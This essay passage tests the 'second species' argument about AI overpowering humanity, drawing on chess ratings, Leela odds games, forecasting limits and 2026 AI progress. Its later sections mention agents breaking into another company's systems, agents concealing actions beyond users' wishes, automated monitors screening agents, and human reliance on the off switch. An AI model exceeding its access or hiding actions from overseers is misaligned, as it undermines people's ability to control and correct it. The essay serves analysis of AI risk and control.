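But the scale needs to measure ability rather than design, because a small difference in design can make a large difference in ability. Yudkowsky himself stresses that human and chimpanzee brains are built almost alike, so an even smaller difference in design might put Einstein far ahead of most people.

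### Vinding's reply

Vinding uses chess ratings as that measure. Under the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is *D* points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

A player rated 700 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), which is about 1/57.2, or 1.7%. The player could score about that much without winning any games, by drawing seven in 200 and losing the rest.

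| Rating deficit | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 700 | 1.7% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

*Chimps, Humans, and AI* gives a human beginner a rating of about 300 and perfect play about 3600. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, which puts him 2,582 points above a beginner and only 718 below perfect play. Yudkowsky's scale would lead us to expect the larger gap to be between the best human and perfect play. Vinding adds that computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

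These figures reflect practice as well as ability. Most of the gap between a beginner and Carlsen presumably comes from years of study, whereas Yudkowsky's scale is about what different minds could do with the same opportunities. Vinding's comparison is therefore better evidence that human *skill* varies widely than that human intelligence does.

For the second species argument, the gap above human experts matters more than how it compares with the gap below them, because a machine seeking control would face people who were already experts. A player rated 700 points below an opponent loses nearly every game, even though 700 is small next to 2,582.

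### Where the ceiling is

The estimate of 3600 for perfect play is closely associated with Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies cheating at chess. He uses an engine (a chess program) to estimate the size of players' errors. In *Truth From Zero* (2017), he explains that perfect play is the point where the line relating skill to rating reaches zero error. In one version of his model, the average error falls from 0.088 for players rated 2200 to 0.057 for players rated 2700, and the line reaches zero at a rating of 3571.

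That means extending the line almost 900 points beyond the players it was fitted to and treating the engine's judgement as perfect. *Chess Accuracy Ratings GOAT* uses a similar approach and gets a rating of 3400 for perfect accuracy, roughly the level of the engine that judged the moves. A better engine would find errors that this one missed, so such methods may measure the limit of the engine rather than of chess.

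In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), Regan also uses draws to estimate the rating of perfect play. He supposes that Viswanathan Anand, then the world champion, could draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player. Anand would then score 1%, which the formula turns into a deficit of about 800 points. Since Anand was rated about 2800, perfect play would be at about 3600. If he could draw only two games in a thousand, the same calculation would give about 4000, which matches an estimate by the chess journalist Frederic Friedel discussed in ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*. The result depends on how often Anand would draw, which no one can measure without a perfect player.

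Another problem is that ratings have meaning only among players who face each other. If every engine's rating rose by 500 points, the formula would predict the same results between engines. Engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines, and people get theirs by playing people, so the two scales are only loosely connected. *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a news report from the Vietnamese outlet VnExpress, puts the strongest engines above 3600, which is higher than Regan's ceiling, so either the ceiling is too low or the scales don't match.

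Draws also make ratings less informative near perfect play. Nobody has solved chess, but the vast majority of games between engines end in draws, according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026). The encyclopedia article *Elo rating* suggests that a strong enough engine would score at least 25% even against perfect play, which would put it no more than 191 points below a perfect player. The article also notes that engines' ratings depend on the openings and opponents they play.

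Perfect play may not have a single rating. A perfect player never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, but several moves often meet that standard. A perfect player that chose the moves hardest for a person to answer would score much better against people than one that chose the moves leading to the quickest draw.

Vinding's comparison holds despite most of this uncertainty. If perfect play were rated 4000, Carlsen's peak rating would be 1,118 points below it, still less than half the gap between his peak and a beginner's rating. But his expected score against a perfect player would fall from about 1.6% to about 0.2%.

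### Games at odds

With a gap of 700 rating points, the stronger player nearly always wins from an equal start. To make the game more even, the stronger player can start with a piece missing, which is called giving *odds*. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that learned by playing against itself, has special versions for playing at odds. The table shows some of their results against strong players.

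| Date | What Leela gave up | Time for each human player | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | knight | rapid and blitz | David Navara | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | knight | rapid and blitz | Awonder Liang | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin | 3.5–4.5 |
| May 2025 | knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
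| Mid-2025 | rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem | 22–9 |
| Early 2026 | queen, in return for a knight | mainly 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

All the named opponents are grandmasters, the highest rank in chess. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so changes in Leela mostly explain why a deficit that was too large for the engine in March 2024 was no longer too large by December. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) says that Navara faced an ordinary neural network and Liang faced one trained for odds games. Ordinary networks played badly with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that they sometimes seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board.

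Extra time helps people a great deal. Benjamin was rated only 2473, but with an hour for each game he won two, drew five and lost one. Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost 13 of his 16 games with the same handicap and much less time. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions on his home computers, reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 such games, without a win. He thought that ten minutes plus five seconds a move would make the match about even for Nakamura.

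Kaufman (2025) recalls in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then expected the extra handicap of a rook to make more difference than it did. Nakamura had also drawn a match in which Leela played without its queen and each player had even less time.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the best test of rook odds at a slow pace. The human players had an average rating of 2166 and could win prize money. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Every player who beat Leela scored at least 97% for accuracy, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

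Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would be about even with a player rated 2400 when it starts without a rook, and with one rated 2600 when it starts without a knight. The knight estimate is based on few games, and Benjamin did better than it implies, though against an earlier version. If Leela's normal strength is about 3600, a rook is worth roughly 1,200 rating points, though it is doubtful how well engine and human ratings can be compared.

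People can still beat the engine when it starts with a larger deficit. When Leela gave up two knights in Jerusalem, it won one game, drew three and lost one against much weaker players. Kaufman suspects that at those odds it would be about even with an adult rated 2000, a good club player but far below a grandmaster. Most strong players would therefore beat it given enough time.

The latest challenge shows how hard it can be to win even a winning position in a fast game. Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong succeeded, after several other grandmasters had tried. Leela often kept the position closed, so that its opponents couldn't easily use their extra material without giving some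 back. Kaufman is sure that Leela's results would get worse with every extra minute on the clock.

The player with more material usually gains by exchanging pieces. Kaufman points out that being behind by five to four is worse than being behind by nine to eight. Leela therefore avoids exchanges and keeps the game complicated. The people who won in Jerusalem found ways to simplify the game.

In a conflict with machines, people would start with a large material advantage, including control of the power stations and the buildings that house the machines' computers. The odds games suggest that such an advantage helps most when people have time to think and keep the situation simple, for example by limiting what a machine can connect to. The games don't show whether the advantage would be closer to a knight or a queen. Chess also leaves out the possibility of recruiting from the other side, as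 Cortés did.

### Why a rating isn't power

Carlsen's skill at chess gives him no control over a beginner away from the board. Chess players agree on the rules, start with equal forces, see the whole position and take turns. None of that has to be true in politics or war, where one side may have more soldiers, hide what it is doing or refuse to take part.

In correspondence chess, players are allowed to use engines, and most games end in draws. A person with a good engine is therefore much harder to beat than a person alone. This would carry over to a conflict with machines only if people had machines of their own that were nearly as capable and that they could trust.

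### Tasks with more and less headroom

In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right replies never loses, so even a superintelligent opponent could do no better than draw. Vinding gives the more useful example of predicting the motion of the planets, which physicists can already do so accurately that a better mind could improve on it only slightly.

Long-range weather forecasts are far from perfect, but they have a different kind of limit. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless. If these errors doubled every two days, halving them at the start would extend a forecast by only two days, and extending it by ten days would take measurements 32 times as accurate. Greater intelligence can get more out of the existing measurements, but it can't make up for missing ones.

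Mental arithmetic is at the other extreme, since any calculator beats everyone at it. Designing drugs and materials probably has plenty of headroom too, because there are far more possible molecules than people could ever examine. Recent AI results in mathematics suggest that proving theorems does as well. Even where a machine can't do a task better, it may be able to do it far faster or in a million places at once.

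The tasks that matter most for control, such as persuading people, running organisations and designing weapons, have no equivalent of an Elo rating with a known ceiling. Chess makes it plausible that some of these tasks can be done better than the best people do them, but it is much weaker evidence of how much better.

### Planning in an unpredictable world

A chess engine can look many moves ahead because the rules never change and nothing is hidden. Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to anticipate people's countermeasures in the same way. Its ability to do so would depend on how predictable people and events are.

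Suppose a plan works only if 20 things happen as expected. A planner who is right about each of them 90% of the time will succeed about 12% of the time. One who is right 99% of the time will succeed about 82% of the time, so better prediction would help a great deal if it is possible. But if chance limits even the best forecaster to 92%, the plan will succeed only about 19% of the time. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for wars, markets or elections, and the answer probably differs between them.

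The sceptical argument is strongest against fixed plans, which a sensible planner doesn't need. Cortés couldn't have predicted the Tlaxcalan alliance, but he took advantage of it when it came. A machine could likewise gather money, allies and information that would be useful however events turned out, and change its plans faster than people could change theirs. But people can adapt too, and acting fast doesn't help when the next step depends on something slow, such as building a factory.

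Luck matters less the more often a contest is repeated. A machine with a 55% chance of winning any one contest has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests, and a better than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Unpredictability therefore protects people much better against a machine that has to risk everything on one attempt than against one that can build up small gains and survive its losses.

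## Current AI systems: which human advantages they have

Chess programs have gained no power over people, because they can only play chess. Language models are much less specialised, and a single model can write software, translate a contract and attempt a proof. Developers increasingly run models as *agents*, programs that take a long series of actions on a computer to finish a task. The human advantages over other animals include general problem solving, inherited knowledge, the ability to add to it, cooperation in large numbers, and hands. AI systems have some of these advantages far more fully than others.

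### General problem solving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that this length rose from about 4 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours in 2026. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR's *June 2026 progress report* says that agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

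Other measures also show rapid progress. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now become too easy within months.

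Most of these tests use tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. Someone running a company or fighting a war rarely has either. AI systems' abilities also vary by field. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics scale in September 2026 but scored 164 on its software engineering scale, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

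General intelligence, as defined earlier, includes both solving problems and learning, and current systems are weaker at learning. A model can learn a new method from instructions and use it for the rest of a task. But its *weights*, the internal settings that training produces, usually stay fixed after training, so it doesn't gain experience in a job as a person does.

### The view that language models transmit culture

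Inherited knowledge is the human advantage that language models most obviously have, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Some researchers think they have little else. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people should think of large models as a successor to writing, print and the library catalogue. On this view, a model is a way for people to use what others have found out.

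Some researchers compare a language model to a market price. A price compresses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, which is useful even though nobody can recover the details from it. A language model similarly compresses a large body of text, then produces new text by predicting likely next words. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants, and on the judgments of people the developer paid to rate the model's answers.

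Farrell and colleagues think this leaves out what makes people intelligent agents. People and other animals perceive a changing world, build theories about it, revise them when the evidence changes and set themselves new goals. Without these abilities, culture would have nothing new to pass on. Farrell and colleagues attribute models' false statements to the lack of any conception of truth, and predict that models will be least accurate in situations that are new or rare in their training data. They argue that making models larger won't change this, although some other kind of artificial system might one day have the missing abilities.

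The statistician Shalizi (2025) describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He and Farrell still held this view in May 2026, when they wrote in *AI as Social Technology* that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

If they are right, the second species argument doesn't apply to language models, since a library doesn't become a rival to its readers by acquiring more books. That would also support Levy's claim that machines would need people to keep producing new knowledge.

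One well-known embarrassment fits the view. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers Bloom had missed, a useful service of the kind a library catalogue provides.

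### Original results in mathematics

A year later the evidence looks very different. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test of 68 Erdős problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and that Bloom considered difficult and important. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It can use an offline library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022 but has no internet access.

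GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
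| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra failed in all 172 of its attempts at the other problems. Epoch spent over $220,000 in total, including the failed attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

Nobody knew a solution to any of these problems when Epoch chose them, so the model can't have reproduced a known one. A solution could still have sat unnoticed in an old paper, as the mistake of October 2025 showed, but that is less likely here because Bloom chose problems that many mathematicians would care about. The test may understate what models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. For example, in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in an 18-page paper, and the Lean version later took 1.2 million lines of code.

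The originality of such results is harder to judge. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a collection of results from Astra. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, but presents it as Astra's own. Another result settled an old question in group theory, and its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called it "creative and at the same time elementary".

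In October OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts written by an unnamed model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A panel of mathematicians advised on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

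Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. By late November about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. A Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement is true, so someone still has to check that the statement matches what mathematicians meant by the original question.

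The Erdős benchmark gives some independent support to the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports solutions to 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by 29 October, many of them from the October manuscripts.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only retrieve information. A verified proof of something nobody had proved before is new knowledge by any ordinary standard, and it is the kind of unfamiliar case in which Farrell and colleagues expected models to do worst. They did suggest that models might find connections no individual had noticed, so their view allows for some recombining of old ideas. But a system that only retrieves information, as a catalogue does, couldn't turn such a connection into a theorem.

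A result can be original even if it builds on earlier papers. Human mathematicians rely on earlier work all the time, and so did the people who improved the kayak. The August results don't show how far a model could get without recent human work to build on.

Farrell and colleagues' point about truth has held up better. In the benchmark, Lean checks each proof, so a model can make any number of failed attempts without doing harm. In October, without such a check, a sign error in one paper went unnoticed and invalidated two others that relied on it. Most useful knowledge can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A claim about a drug or a bridge needs an experiment, which takes time and can go wrong.

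People may also struggle to understand what machines discover. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found one manuscript so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If machines could build on such results and people couldn't, that would suggest the second threshold discussed earlier. So far the problem looks more like bad writing, which OpenAI says it will improve. Mathematicians are also adopting AI quickly. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged its use, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

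### AI systems in AI research

New methods of building AI might give a machine a lot of power, unlike new theorems, which give it little, because those methods could make the next machine better at finding still more methods. Anthropic publishes estimates of how much of its research Claude does, based on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At the level called "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none.

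The figure comes from Anthropic's internal records, such as Slack messages, and the company's own models did the rating, so outsiders can't easily check it. It measures who does the work, not how much the work matters. A researcher who spends a morning choosing the right experiment may contribute more than an agent that spends a week running it.

A small independent study suggests that this difference matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are limited evidence, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may judge other answers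 harshly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), doubts that AI can come to improve itself "simply by hill climbing at scale", meaning by making many small measurable gains, but he is very open to the possibility that the limits on AI's judgement and creativity will shift quickly.

The best evidence on the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and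 tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

These numbers are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

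Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and even if the answers were accurate, the effect on the company could be much smaller. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time, so the company would work only about twice as fast.

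METR's estimate is some evidence that the speed-up Yudkowsky's argument predicts has begun, although people still direct the work. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, broadly agreed with METR. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this.

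### Groups of agents

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra* reports that OpenAI has stressed Astra's ability to coordinate several agents over long periods. But large numbers made humans powerful only because people could build on others' work, and experiments testing whether groups of models can do this have had mixed results.

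Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether models could develop a habit of cooperation in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve copies of a model played a game in which every point an agent gave away was worth two to the recipient. The more successful half survived into the next generation, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Over ten generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous and so ended up with more points, while groups running on GPT-4o did not. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that a group can improve from one generation to the next without any change to its members' weights.

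Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, accumulates technical improvements. A language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. This process produced a method of multiplying two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The system keeps several partly separate populations of programs, much like the partly connected groups that did best in Derex and Boyd's experiment with people.

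Knowledge can also be lost as it passes from one model to the next. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each new one on text generated by the one before. Rare information disappeared first, and the later models' output became repetitive and strange. Keeping some of the original human text in the training data greatly reduced the damage.

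Henrich's model of Tasmania, in which a skill survives only if learners copy an unusually good example, explains this difference quite well. AlphaEvolve has a test that picks out such examples, whereas Shumailov's chain of models had no such test. Groups of agents should therefore accumulate knowledge fastest where they can easily tell good work from bad, as in programming and formal mathematics.

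Agents can also cooperate without anyone intending it, as METR found in August 2026 when it investigated a case involving many of them.

### Acting in the physical world

AI systems are furthest behind people in using a body. Most of their successes here are narrow. By the end of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 100 million miles, and Amazon had over a million robots in its warehouses, mostly moving shelves and parcels. No robot on sale can do the whole job of an electrician or a nurse.

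This matters less when the target is a computer. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A machine can also get physical work done by persuading or paying people. But people can refuse, and the machine would still depend on them to build the power stations and make the chips.

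### Copying, speed and shared weights

Machines can be copied, which is their clearest advantage over any human group. Suppose, for illustration, that raising and educating one human expert takes 25 years and $500,000, and that training an equally good model costs $1 billion. The first model costs 2,000 times as much as the expert, but its training cost can be divided among all its copies.

| Experts needed | Training cost per person | Training cost per copy |
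|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| 2,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 30,000 | $500,000 | about $33,000 |
| 1 million | $500,000 | $1,000 |

Copying an AI model is also much faster than training another human expert, which takes 25 years. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is eight trillion bits. A connection that carries ten billion bits a second can send it to another data centre in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

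Astra's two successes in Epoch's benchmark cost about $15 an hour. At that price, running 30,000 agents around the clock would cost about $3.9 billion a year. The supply of computers therefore limits how many copies a developer can use, much as food limits the size of an animal population. But unlike a growing animal, a new copy has all its skills immediately, and its owner can switch it to other work when demand changes.

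Machines can also work fast. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and check it. The problem is a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians working on it alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the 88 hours don't include all the human work behind the solution.

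Speed helps an agent less when it has to wait for people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people to answer questions or approve something. Even an agent that thought instantly would finish such a session only 1.25 times as fast, because it would still have to wait. Letting agents proceed without asking would save much more time, which gives the company a reason to reduce human supervision even if nobody wants less supervision for its own sake.

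If developers train one AI model on a new surgical technique, every copy of the new version has it because the copies share the same weights, whereas human surgeons each have to learn it separately. The technique therefore spreads without the copying losses in Henrich's model.

The disadvantage is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a group averages its members' estimates of some quantity, and the correlation between any two members' errors is *r*. A group of *n* members is then only as accurate as

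*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than five. Different instructions and different information would lower the correlation, as would using models from several companies. Sameness matters less when a test can pick out a single right answer, since one success in a thousand attempts is then enough. But many of Astra's repeated attempts at the Erdős problems went nowhere, so running the same model again is no guarantee of a new idea.

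### Built by people rather than evolved

Bostrom pointed out that people have the advantage of moving first. They also have continuing control over AI systems, which gorillas never had over humans. People decide which models to keep, and they provide the electricity and can switch it off.

Selection by people probably makes AI systems more useful and obedient than natural selection would. Christiano's case for gradual progress depends on developers selecting for usefulness, and they can also select for good behaviour. Dogs are a better comparison here than gorillas, because people turned wolves into fairly safe companions by choosing which animals to keep.

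But breeders can select only for what they observe, and so can AI developers. A model that behaves well may have the goals its developers wanted, or it may have learned what they reward. METR's June 2026 report classifies incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and by how much it tried to hide this. An agent that conceals its actions makes selection less reliable, because developers may reward the concealment along with the result.

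Developers have shown that they can stop their own AI work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted some of its work, then resumed part of it under stronger controls and left the rest paused. This doesn't show that people can stop AI development as a whole. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in September 2026, several rival companies supported him, but President Trump and the head of the chip maker Nvidia did not. People dominate gorillas without agreeing among themselves about what to do with them, but controlling machines may require more agreement, because a country or company that stops alone can fall behind one that continues.

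The usual reply is that machines may come to depend less on people. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, might make people more likely to lose control. METR found that Anthropic's research still advances mainly through AI assistance, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

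Supervision already depends heavily on machines. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor screens agents' actions before they are carried out. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. This arrangement is sensible because no human staff could read a billion decisions, but it keeps people safe only if the monitors are reliable.

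People may also become less willing to use the off switch, even if it still works, because they rely too heavily on AI agents to shut them down. In March 2026 Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its human employees for the first time. A company that relied on agents for most of its work would lose that work by shutting them down, and a country whose hospitals and power grid relied on them would lose much more.

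AI systems will probably depend on people longest for electricity, chips and repairs. A model can take over a programmer's work as soon as it is good enough, but taking over a mine or a chip factory would require many capable robots, and people would have to build the first of them.
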